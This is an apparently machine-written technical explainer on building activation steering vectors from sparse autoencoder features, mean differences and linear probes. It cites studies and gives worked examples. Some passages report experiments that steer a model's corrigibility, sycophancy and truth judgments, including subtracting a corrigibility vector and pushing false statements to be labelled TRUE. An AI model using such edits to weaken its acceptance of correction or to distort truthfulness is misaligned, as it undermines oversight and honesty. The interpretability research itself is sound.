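# How activation steering vectors are built and how their components are weighted

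## Steering a model with a weighted sum of directions

Activation steering controls what a large language model writes by changing numbers inside the model, called activations, while it runs. It leaves the trained parameters fixed and doesn't require changing the user's prompt. A researcher finds a direction in the activations that is associated with some property, such as a positive tone or the topic of weddings, and adds a multiple of that direction to them as the model generates text. Prompting and fine-tuning (further training of the parameters) are the usual ways to control a model's output. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that steering is appealing because a prompt gives no explicit control over how strongly a behaviour shows, and fine-tuning requires more training and changes the parameters.

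The added direction is called a steering vector. Most steering vectors are, or can be rewritten as, weighted sums of simpler directions. Methods for building them differ mainly in which directions they sum and how they set the weights.

### The hidden state and the steering operation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. This list is the token's hidden state, also called its activation or residual-stream vector. It has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL and 4,096 in Llama 3.1-8B, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from the hidden states and adds it to them. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare this running total, the residual stream, to a shared memory because a layer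 adds to it without completely overwriting it. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

Since each layer's contribution is one more term in a sum, an experimenter can slip in a term too. Let h be the hidden state at some chosen layer, v the steering vector and α a single number, the strength. The steered hidden state is

h′ = h + αv

and the remaining layers carry on from h′ exactly as they would have from h. A negative α pushes the other way. The operation owes its present form to Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, who called it activation addition: they ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the input of the same layer while the model processed a new prompt. They added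 it at a chosen stretch of token positions, whereas many other methods add the same vector at every position.

The edit is simple arithmetic, but its effects are complex because the later layers are nonlinear. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, a fixed vector can affect the output differently depending on the hidden state it is applied to and the computation that follows.

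### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Many recent methods take their directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder turns the hidden state into a long list of activations, one per dictionary entry, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximate hidden state:

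z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

Here W_enc is a learned matrix, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and F is the size of the dictionary. Each entry i is a feature. Its activation zᵢ measures how strongly it fires on the token, and its decoder direction dᵢ is the direction it contributes to the hidden state. The function σ sets most activations to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with a σ that replaces negative values with zero. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses a learned threshold for each feature and sets values below it to zero.

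Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the activations, and the penalty keeps the number of terms in the sum small. Templeton and colleagues multiply each activation in that penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing ĥ by shrinking zᵢ and stretching dᵢ in proportion. A steering weight on a feature also means little unless the length of the feature's direction is fixed. The simplest convention is to give every dᵢ length 1.

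A feature has both an encoder row and a decoder direction, and either could in principle be used for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, prefer the decoder because the encoder serves to detect the feature, and a good detector may include terms unrelated to the signal it detects. The decoder direction describes what the hidden state looks like when the feature is present, which is closer to what one wants to add.

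There are two common ways to steer with a single feature f. One is plain addition, h′ = h + αd_f. The other is clamping, which sets the feature's activation to a fixed value c and rebuilds the hidden state from the edited list. The rebuilt state would lose whatever the SAE fails to capture, and that can be a lot: the reconstructions of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to about a third outside. So the procedure saves the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ, edits z_f, decodes, and adds e back. After the cancellations, what remains is

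h′ = h + (c − z_f) d_f

Clamping therefore adds d_f with a strength that varies from token to token. With c = 10, a token where the feature's activation is 0 receives 10 units of d_f, a token where it is 3 receives 7, and a token where it is 12 loses 2. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tests a one-sided version that raises activations below c to c and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Components, weights and strength

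Nothing restricts the experimenter to one feature. The general form is

v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_k d_k

where the dᵢ are the components and the wᵢ are signed numbers, the weights. The components can be SAE features, the outputs of attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) or the hidden states of individual examples. Even the "Love" minus "Hate" vector has this form, with two components and the weights 1 and −1.

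Building such a vector requires choosing which components enter the sum, what weight each one gets, and how large α should be. Many methods choose the components and weights together, which makes it hard to tell afterwards why a vector worked. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) uses an algorithm whose steps can be examined individually. It adds SAE features to the sum one at a time, recomputes the weights of all the features chosen so far after each addition, and leaves the strength to a separate sweep. On Gemma-2-9B, the sweep ran from −180 to 300 in steps of 30, with 100 features in the sum.

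Doubling every weight wᵢ and halving the strength α gives the same edit, so only the signs and ratios of the weights matter. Wu and colleagues remove this ambiguity for nearly all their methods by scaling the final direction to length 1. They then set α to a steering factor times the largest activation they recorded for the concept.

Running a ready-made steering vector through an SAE's encoder gives incomplete and misleading feature weights, because SAE activations are never negative. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) points out that a vector built as the difference between two groups of examples must have negative weights on some features, namely those that fire more in the subtracted group. The encoder returns zero for these features. A negative weight on one feature can also produce a positive activation on another feature that points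 in roughly the opposite direction.

A small example in two dimensions shows how the parts combine. Take the components d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, and the weights 2 and −1. Then

v = 2·(1, 0) − 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, −0.8)

The two directions have a dot product of 0.6, so each unit of d₁ also moves the state 0.6 units along d₂. The two units of d₁ therefore add 1.2 along d₂, and the weight of −1 on d₂ subtracts 1, so the state ends up 0.2 further along d₂ despite the negative weight. A weight of −1.2 would leave the position along d₂ unchanged. A weight sets how much of a component goes into the sum, which can differ from how far the state moves along that component.

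Real SAEs can't avoid this overlap. Morise's dictionary for Llama 3.1-8B has 65,536 features in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where at most 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), steering with a feature whose decoder direction has many close neighbours also activates those neighbours. If they promote the same behaviour, the feature needs less strength to produce it than an isolated feature would. If they don't, the same mechanism would presumably cause unintended behaviour.

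### Observational and interventional weights

A researcher can base a component's weight on observational or interventional evidence. An observational weight uses only activations and labels. The researcher runs the model on example texts, records how strongly each component is present, and calculates an average, a correlation or a regression coefficient. An interventional weight depends on how the output changes when the researcher adds the component to the hidden state, removes it or replaces it.

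Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, make the distinction exact. Let H stand for the activations that a prompt produces and F(H) for the output of interest, for instance the log-probability of the correct answer. A quantity is observational if the joint distribution of activations and outputs over the observed prompts determines it. An intervention replaces H with H + Δ(H), where Δ is the edit, and its effect is the average of F(H + Δ(H)) − F(H). The familiar techniques are different choices of Δ. For a feature with direction d of length 1 and activation z, they are:

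| Technique | Edit to the hidden state | Same for every prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by addition | αd | yes |
| Clamping to c | (c − z)d | no |
| Ablation to zero | −zd | no |
| Ablation to a reference mean r | (r − z)d | no |
| Patching in the activation z* from another prompt | (z* − z)d | no |

An interventional weight depends on which of these edits is used to measure it. Ablating a feature has no effect on a token where the feature is inactive, but adding its direction there may have a large effect, so the two edits can produce different rankings of the same features.

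Guo and colleagues prove that observational data do not in general determine the effect of an edit, and the two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the hidden state is (x, 0) for every text in the sample, and three models have outputs F = x, F = x + 5y and F = x − 5y. Since y is always 0, the three outputs are identical on the sample, and so is every average, correlation and regression coefficient computed from them. But adding d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) to the hidden state raises the first output by 0.6, raises the second by 4.6 and lowers the third by 3.4. The sample therefore can't be used to determine the size of the change, or even its sign.

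The hidden states in this example were chosen to vary in only some directions, but any small sample in a high-dimensional space has the same limitation. Differences among n hidden states span at most n − 1 directions, and Guo and colleagues have at most eleven prompts in each evaluation group because they compare only prompts that share the same task, answer and length. The theorem does make the generous assumption that the output could be almost any smooth function of the hidden state. Someone who knew more about how trained models behave far from the hidden states they usually produce could rule out some of the alternatives. Observational weights may well steer in the right direction, but the data that produced them cannot guarantee it, so the weights have to be tested by experiment.

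Access to the model's parameters makes it possible to estimate the effects of edits with less compute than running each one. The gradient of F gives the output's local sensitivity to each entry of the hidden state, and the average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H) estimates the effect of a small edit using one backward pass per prompt. This estimate is called the attribution. It approximates the effect of an intervention without performing it, and it is reliable only to the extent that the output changes roughly in proportion to the edit.

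Gradient descent can produce either observational or interventional weights. A probe, which is a classifier that predicts a label from hidden states, can yield observational weights even when trained by gradient descent, because its training never changes what the model computes. A vector is interventional if it is inserted into the model during training and adjusted according to its effect on the model's output.

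### How experimenters score steering

Comparing methods requires a common task, and the most widely used one is AxBench, the benchmark of Wu and colleagues. It starts from short descriptions of concepts, which come from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, and uses 500 of them for each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For each concept a method gets 144 training examples, half of them responses that express the concept and half ordinary responses. The steered model then answers ten everyday instructions that have nothing in particular to do with the concept. A second language model acts as judge and gives each answer a 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: how well it incorporates the concept (C), how well it relates to the instruction (I), and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

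score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

with a score of 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, where the ordinary average would still have been 1.33. A response that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge in perfect English and never addresses the question earns nothing, and neither does a flawless answer that leaves the bridge out.

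Each method is tested at 14 steering factors. For each concept, five of the ten instructions are used to choose the best factor and the other five to score the method, so its score isn't inflated by choosing a factor that happens to suit the test instructions.

Steering strength needs care because pushing harder usually brings out more of the concept and does more damage to everything else. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) treats the damage as distortion of the model's next-token predictions, which can be measured without a judge. Suppose vector A reaches a concept rating of 1.5 and lowers fluency by 0.6 points, while vector B reaches 1.0 and lowers it by 0.1. These two points don't show which vector is better, since B might overtake A or collapse at a higher strength. Setting the same α for both does not help, because α has no common unit. Morise warns that even the same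 method's strengths on Llama and Gemma are not directly comparable, because the two SAEs normalise activations differently. The vectors can instead be compared by how much of the concept each brings out for the same amount of damage.

AxBench's harmonic mean only partly matches methods on side effects. It finds each method's best compromise between expressing the concept and preserving quality, but two methods may reach theirs at different levels of damage. Morise instead reports the best result among strengths that keep a five-point rating for fluency and format at or above 4.5 on Llama and 4.9 on Gemma. Yang and colleagues plot concept rating against side effects across steering strengths. They define a side effect as the unsteered model's score minus the steered model's score on the same prompts, so the model's existing weaknesses don't count against the vector. The side effects they measure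 extend beyond AxBench's two quality ratings to general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Two vectors with equal fluency can differ on any of these, so a comparison at a matched side effect holds only for the side effects measured.

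## The difference between two averages, and what it contains

One of the simplest ways to build a steering vector gives every example in a group the same weight. A researcher runs the model on texts that show some property and on texts that lack it, averages the hidden states of each group at one layer, and subtracts. With n₊ hidden states in the positive group and n₋ in the negative group, the mean difference is

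v = (1/n₊)(sum of positive hidden states) − (1/n₋)(sum of negative hidden states)

The components are the hidden states, with weights 1/n₊ and −1/n₋. These weights are observational, since they depend only on the labels and group sizes. The formula doesn't specify which tokens to include. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) averages over every token of every response, which gives long responses more influence than short ones.

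Pairing each positive example with a negative one allows the two groups to be alike in everything except the property. It does not change the arithmetic, because the mean difference equals the average of the differences within pairs.

### Contrastive activation addition

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) builds closely matched pairs from multiple-choice questions. Each question has two answers, (A) and (B), one of which matches the target behaviour. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, one question is whether the model consents to its developers' wish that it use more slang. The experimenter runs the model on the question twice, once ending with the letter of the matching answer and once with the other letter. The difference between the two hidden states at the answer letter is one sample of the behaviour's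 direction, and the average of these differences over hundreds of questions is the steering vector. During generation, the experimenter multiplies the vector by a strength and adds it at every token position after the user's prompt.

The two prompts in a pair differ only in the answer letter, so most of the question's contribution to the hidden state cancels, but the letter's contribution remains. Panickssery and colleagues found that the hidden states always separate by letter, while separation by behaviour emerges only about a third of the way through the layers. If the matching answer were always (A), the vector would include the difference between having written A and having written B. Randomising which letter goes with the behaviour makes that difference positive in about half the pairs and negative in the rest, so it averages out.

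On Llama 2 13B Chat, with 50 held-out questions and a strength of 1, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the answer matching the behavior from 0.57 to 0.83. Subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) instead lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting that vector lowered it to 0.56.

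Turner and colleagues build their "Love" minus "Hate" vector from a single pair of prompts. They pad the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, then subtract the activations position by position. The difference contains the shift the experimenter wants plus whatever else is peculiar to those two prompts. Averaging over n independent pairs shrinks the peculiar part roughly in proportion to 1/√n, which is the main reason for using hundreds of pairs.

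Pair differences can also be summarised by their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. *Representation Engineering* (2023) uses this component and sets its sign from the labels, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. The first principal component can point in a very different direction from the mean. For example, the pair differences (2, 3), (2, −3), (2, 1) and (2, −1) have a mean of (2, 0), the shift they all share. They vary only in the second coordinate, so their first principal component is (0, 1), perpendicular to the mean.

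Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that the mean of the differences is the vector v that minimises the average squared distance between h₋ + v and h₊. They compared the methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, steering at layer 13 towards seven behaviours. The mean difference gave the answer matching the behaviour the highest average probability on all seven. For corrigibility, that probability was 86%, against 64% with the first principal component. On the corrigibility data, the two groups differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the first principal component. The answer letters are a likely cause, because alternating them removes their effect from the mean but adds a lot of variance.

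The theorem is about distances between hidden states, and those distances need not track changes in the output. It also covers only the step from negative examples to positive ones. For every behaviour, adding the mean difference lowered the probability of the matching answer by 7 to 53 percentage points on questions where the unsteered model already preferred that answer.

### Spread and confounds

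The mean difference depends only on the two averages, not on the spread within each group. Suppose the averages differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first coordinate and 10 in the second. The mean difference is (1, 1), although the second coordinate barely distinguishes the groups. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) relates the mean difference to Fisher's linear discriminant, which multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-group scatter. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this would weight the first 10,000 times as heavily as the second. Probes can make a similar correction, though a direction that separates the groups better won't necessarily steer better.

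Confounds are a more practical worry, because averaging over more examples removes accidental differences between the groups but not systematic ones. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) planted a confound. For ten AxBench concepts they built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Their vector was the concept's average minus the mean of all the concepts' averages. With the skewed set, the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, and the AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the part of the vector along the topic direction brought the score back to 0.583, so that part accounted for essentially all of the loss.

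That repair requires topic labels. Xenos and colleagues also tested a repair that doesn't need them. It keeps only the part of the vector in directions where the target concept's hidden states vary more than those of the other concepts. It scored 0.543 on the skewed data. On ordinary AxBench data it beat the plain mean difference by 0.36 to 0.47 points on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, so ordinary contrasts probably contain a good deal of unwanted material too.

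Some contrasts mix several concepts because the property is broad. Hiramatsu and colleagues subtracted the average for general instructions from the average for questions about medical research. They steered Qwen2.5-7B with the result at layer 20 and asked a language model to name the most prominent new concept in each answer. The concepts included immune signalling, mouse models, scientific studies and a rise in fuel consumption from heavy traffic. They then trained a 16-feature SAE on differences between individual positive and negative hidden states. After filtering, four directions remained, which corresponded to cell-signalling terms, treatment jargon, references to research findings, and diseases. The concepts these directions produced were more alike across answers, with an average similarity of 0.329 against 0.205 for the mean difference. Some of that gain came from the filtering,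 which also made randomly chosen differences more consistent.

### Which hidden states to average

Contrastive activation addition reads the hidden state at the answer letter, after the model has "given" its answer. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that is a good place to read it. The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 targets in four families: mentioning an ordinary thing such as coffee (11 targets), adopting a persona or style (7), refusing (1), and giving readable nonsense (1). A generation counted as a success only if a judge model found that it expressed the target and was still normal, readable text. The experiments changed only the source of the hidden states, and kept the way of adding the vector and the search over layers and strengths the same.

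The source text was a prompt that asked for the behaviour, an answer that showed it, or both. The hidden state was either the last token's or the average over all tokens. The success rates below are averages over four or five methods of turning the hidden states into a vector, including the mean difference.

| Source text | Hidden state used | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
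| Prompt only | last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | mean | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | mean | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | last token | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Answer only | mean | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

Texts that visibly display the behaviour gave the worst steering vectors, and the last token before the model begins to answer gave the best. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful signal lies in states where the model is about to produce the behaviour. To test this more precisely, they used prompts that stop just before the target would appear. When the target is dogs, such a prompt gives an instruction and three examples, then ends with the unfinished answer "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The last hidden state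 of these prompts gave the best steering in all three models.

With style, it is hard to separate what a model has written from what it is about to write, because a model halfway through an emoji-heavy answer is also about to write more emojis. Ye and colleagues therefore used 16 tasks, such as giving the antonym of a word, that are finished once the answer appears. In these tasks, hidden states from just before the answer steered far better than averages over text that included the answer.

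They also removed the part of the answer-based vectors that lay along a direction built from the pre-answer states. For vectors built from both the prompt and the answer, this lowered success from 0.521 to 0.305 on Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 on Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 on Llama, a drop of more than a third on each model.

The choice of negative examples mattered as much. The state before an unfinished answer also encodes the question, the chat format and the half-written sentence. Ye and colleagues therefore subtracted the hidden state for the same question and unfinished answer, without the instruction and examples that call for the target. They then averaged the differences over these very closely matched pairs. Compared with ordinary negative examples, this raised success from 0.601 to 0.863 on Gemma, from 0.348 to 0.546 on Llama and from 0.584 to 0.725 on Qwen.

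The first principal component did better here than in Im and Li's tests. With ordinary negatives, it beat the mean on all three models, by 0.17 on Gemma. With matched negatives, the two tied on Gemma, and the component led by less than 0.05 on the others. Much of its advantage may have come from leaving out shared content that careful pairing also removes. These are the best scores from a search over layers and strengths, so a setting fixed in advance would score lower. When Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions, the last token of the prompt still beat the average over answers.

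### Writing the vector as a sum of features

Because an SAE writes every hidden state as a sum of features plus an error e, it also gives a decomposition of the mean difference. Averaging h = b_dec + z₁d₁ + … + z_F d_F + e over each group and subtracting gives

v = Δz₁ d₁ + Δz₂ d₂ + … + Δz_F d_F + Δe

where Δzᵢ is the mean activation of feature i in the positive group minus its mean activation in the negative group, and Δe is the same difference for the error. The offset b_dec cancels. To first order, then, the mean difference gives each feature a weight equal to the difference in its mean activation. A feature that averages 5 on the positive texts and 2 on the negative ones gets a weight of 3, one that averages 1 and 4 gets −3, and one that fires equally on both gets 0. Morise builds a baseline vector from these weights by keeping the largest and the most negative ones and setting the rest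 to zero.

The approximation drops Δe. *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) justifies this by assuming that the error is about the same for every token. But if the SAE has no feature for the property that separates the groups, Δe contains the part of the difference that represents that property.

Running the finished vector through the SAE's encoder doesn't recover these weights, and the missing negative values are only part of the reason. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi built a corrigibility vector from 340 prompt pairs at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, then encoded both it and a vector of zeros with a Gemma Scope SAE. The strongest feature had an activation of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zeros, and the next strongest had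 36.34 and 35.94, so these activations came mostly from the encoder's own offset.

The encoder formula shows why. Before σ is applied, encoding two hidden states and subtracting the results gives W_enc(h₊ − h₋), because the offset b_enc cancels. Encoding their difference gives W_enc(h₊ − h₋) + b_enc. The steering vector is much shorter than a typical hidden state, so the offset dominates the result. Scaling the vector up to a typical length doesn't fix this, because subtraction has removed a large component that hidden states contain whatever the text. The offset is there to balance that component. For the strongest feature, the offset is 86.20, and in ordinary text the component is negative enough to bring the total back to around zero.

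Negative weights, which the encoder can't return, are also common. Of the features that fired on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative ones. One of them, feature 14004, showed up in the encoding only as a positive activation on feature 3517, which rarely fired on any of the prompts but has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with feature 14004. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the prompts first and then subtracting, which produces the weights Δzᵢ but introduces two SAE errors for every pair.

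When only the vector v is available, a researcher can skip the encoder and look for a few decoder directions whose weighted sum, with positive or negative weights, comes close to v. Matching pursuit is a greedy way to do this. It picks the feature whose direction has the largest dot product with v in absolute value, uses that dot product as the weight, subtracts the weighted direction, and repeats on what is left. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that each step leaves a remainder perpendicular to the direction just chosen and that the reconstruction error never increases.

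The earlier vector v = (1.4, −0.8) was built from d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with weights 2 and −1. Its dot products with the two directions are 1.4 and 0.2, so the algorithm first takes d₁ with a weight of 1.4, which leaves (0, −0.8). It then takes d₂ with a weight of −0.64. Further rounds move the weights towards 2 and −1. Some versions of pursuit refit all the chosen weights after each addition, which here would give 2 and −1 as soon as both directions were in the sum.

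*Line of Sight* (2025) applied a sparse approximation of this kind to steering vectors for image classes in a vision-language model. Sums of as few as 20 SAE features steered about as well as the original vectors. Features with positive weights fired on images of the class that the vector added, and features with negative weights fired on images of the class it subtracted.

Many sets of weights usually fit the same vector, though, because an SAE has more features than the hidden state has dimensions. A negative weight on feature 14004 and a positive weight on feature 3517 move the hidden state in similar directions. To tell which of them describes the prompts, we need the activations on those prompts, not just the vector.

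Neither kind of decomposition shows that every term helps. Mayne and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-2 XL in which removing apparently irrelevant SAE features from a steering vector sometimes improved its steering.

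## Probe weights: reading a concept and changing it

A linear probe scores a text by taking the dot product of its hidden state h with a fitted direction w, and predicts that the text has the property if the score passes a threshold. Unlike the mean difference, w depends on how widely the hidden states vary within each group. Since w has one entry for each entry of h, a researcher can also add it to h as a steering vector, though a direction that predicts the property well may not steer well.

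### Logistic regression and the Fisher discriminant

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and adjusts w and the offset b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on the squared length of w. With that penalty the fitted direction is, up to scale, a weighted sum of the training examples:

w = sum over all examples of (y − p) × (hidden state)

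Here y is 1 for an example with the property and 0 for one without it. A positive example gets a weight of 0.01 if the probe assigns it a probability of 0.99, and 0.40 if the probability is 0.60, so the examples that are hard to classify have the most influence on the direction. With a very heavy penalty, every p stays near 0.5, the weights become nearly equal in size, and w approaches the direction of the mean difference if the groups are the same size. With a light penalty and groups that a flat boundary can separate, w approaches the maximum-margin direction, which depends only on the examples closest to the boundary. The groups are often separable because hidden states have thousands of dimensions and researchers often fit probes to fewer examples than that.

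The Fisher discriminant multiplies the mean difference Δμ by the inverse of the within-group covariance Σ, a matrix that records how much each coordinate varies inside the groups and how the coordinates vary together:

w = Σ⁻¹ Δμ

This direction maximizes the gap between the groups' average scores relative to the spread of scores inside each group. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score separates them better. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that, in that case, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction.

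When there are fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse. The usual repair adds a ridge term λ to every diagonal entry:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

The formula multiplies the part of Δμ along each principal axis of the within-group variation by λ/(e + λ), where e is the variance on that axis. With λ = 1, the factor is 1 for an axis with no variance, 1/2 for an axis with variance 1, and 1/100 for an axis with variance 99. These axes are the components of the vector, and the ridge term controls how far their weights depart from those in the mean difference. As λ grows, every factor approaches 1 and the vector approaches the mean difference.

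### Filters and patterns

A hidden state with only two coordinates shows how an excellent probe can make an odd steering vector. Let

h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n

where s is the concept, +1 when the property is present and −1 when it is absent, and n is random noise with variance 1 that the two coordinates share. The average hidden state is (1, 0) with the property and (−1, 0) without it, so the mean difference is (2, 0). The second coordinate tells us nothing about the concept when taken alone. It is still valuable to a probe because it measures the noise, and subtracting it leaves the concept: h₁ − h₂ is exactly s.

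Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 1. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives a direction proportional to (1.1, −1), which is (0.74, −0.67) at length 1. With λ = 10, it gives (11, −1), or (1.00, −0.09) at length 1. The table also shows how well each direction reads the concept, measured by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The figures assume Gaussian noise.

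| Ridge term | Direction | AUROC | Change in h₂ when the push raises h₁ by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.74, −0.67) | 1.00 | −1.82 |
| 1 | (0.89, −0.45) | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | (1.00, −0.09) | 0.94 | −0.18 |
| none (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0 |

Raising h₁ by 2 turns the average example without the property into the average example with it. Using the best probes' weights to raise h₁ by 2 also lowers h₂, although the concept does not influence h₂.

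Stefan Haufe and colleagues named the two directions in 2014 in work on neuroimaging. A filter is the direction that extracts a signal from the data, and a pattern is the direction in which the data move when the signal changes. Multiplying a filter by the full covariance of the hidden states, computed over both groups together, gives its pattern. In the example, the full covariance has 2 and 1 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so the filter (1, −1) has the pattern (1, 0).

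In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) apply the distinction to steering and show that the pattern of the Fisher discriminant is always proportional to the mean difference. The full covariance equals Σ plus π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, where π is the share of examples that have the property, and multiplying this by Σ⁻¹Δμ gives a multiple of Δμ. If steering is meant to imitate how the hidden state changes with the concept, the pattern is the natural choice.

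This argument is incomplete because the effect of a push depends on what the later layers do with the hidden state. If they use only h₁, one unit of the mean difference direction raises the quantity they use by 1, and one unit of the λ = 0.1 probe direction raises it by 0.74. If they compute h₁ − h₂, as a good probe would, the same pushes raise it by 1 and 1.41, so the probe direction has the larger effect. Pushing along the probe direction would still disturb any other computation that uses h₂. Both directions get their weights from observational data, so only an experiment can decide between them.

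### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark ran an early experiment of this kind, motivated by the same worry about logistic regression. If a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it, logistic regression tilts its direction away from the unrelated feature to avoid interference. It therefore misses the truth direction even when the training data contain no confound.

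They collected hidden states from Llama 2 models at the end of simple statements, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and computed a logistic-regression direction and a mean-difference direction from each set of statements. They then prompted the model with two Spanish-English translations labelled TRUE or FALSE and a third without a label. They added a direction to the hidden states of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's preference between TRUE and FALSE moved. A score of 0 means no movement, and a score of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. Each cell gives the logistic-regression score and then the mean-difference score.

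| Training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
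| Likely or unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

They report that the mean difference did better in seven of eight conditions, although the two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. The advantage is large on the 13B model but small on the 70B model, where most scores for both methods are already close to 1 when the edit turns true statements into false ones. In the same year Li and colleagues, whose inference-time intervention edits attention heads, also found that the mean difference can steer better than a probe.

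Probe accuracy predicted steering poorly in other ways too. On the 13B model, adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" training statements made the probes more accurate on the Spanish translations but cut the mean difference's steering effect from 0.71 to 0.26. The last row of the table uses text unrelated to facts that ends in either the model's most likely next word or its hundredth most likely. Probes trained on this text did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, yet its mean difference had steering effects of 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and the probability of the text correlate at 0.95 in the translation statements.

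Some of the gap on the 13B model may come from how they scaled the vectors, which gave the probe direction a weaker push. They set each vector's length so that adding it to the average false statement raised that statement's score, on the direction's own probe, to match the average true statement's. This makes the logistic regression vector shorter than the mean-difference vector whenever the two directions differ. In the two-coordinate example, the λ = 0.1 vector would have a length of 1.48 and the mean-difference vector a length of 2.

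### The range between the discriminant and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker fix this by comparing directions at equal side effects. Instead of comparing only two directions, they also test a family, w_λ, which runs from a covariance-adjusted discriminant to the mean difference. They measure λ in units of τ, the average within-group variance per dimension, because hidden states have very different scales in different models. For example, τ is about 0.01 in Llama and several thousand in Gemma. At λ = τ, the ridge term counts as much as the measured covariance. The main experiments use 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus the mean difference.

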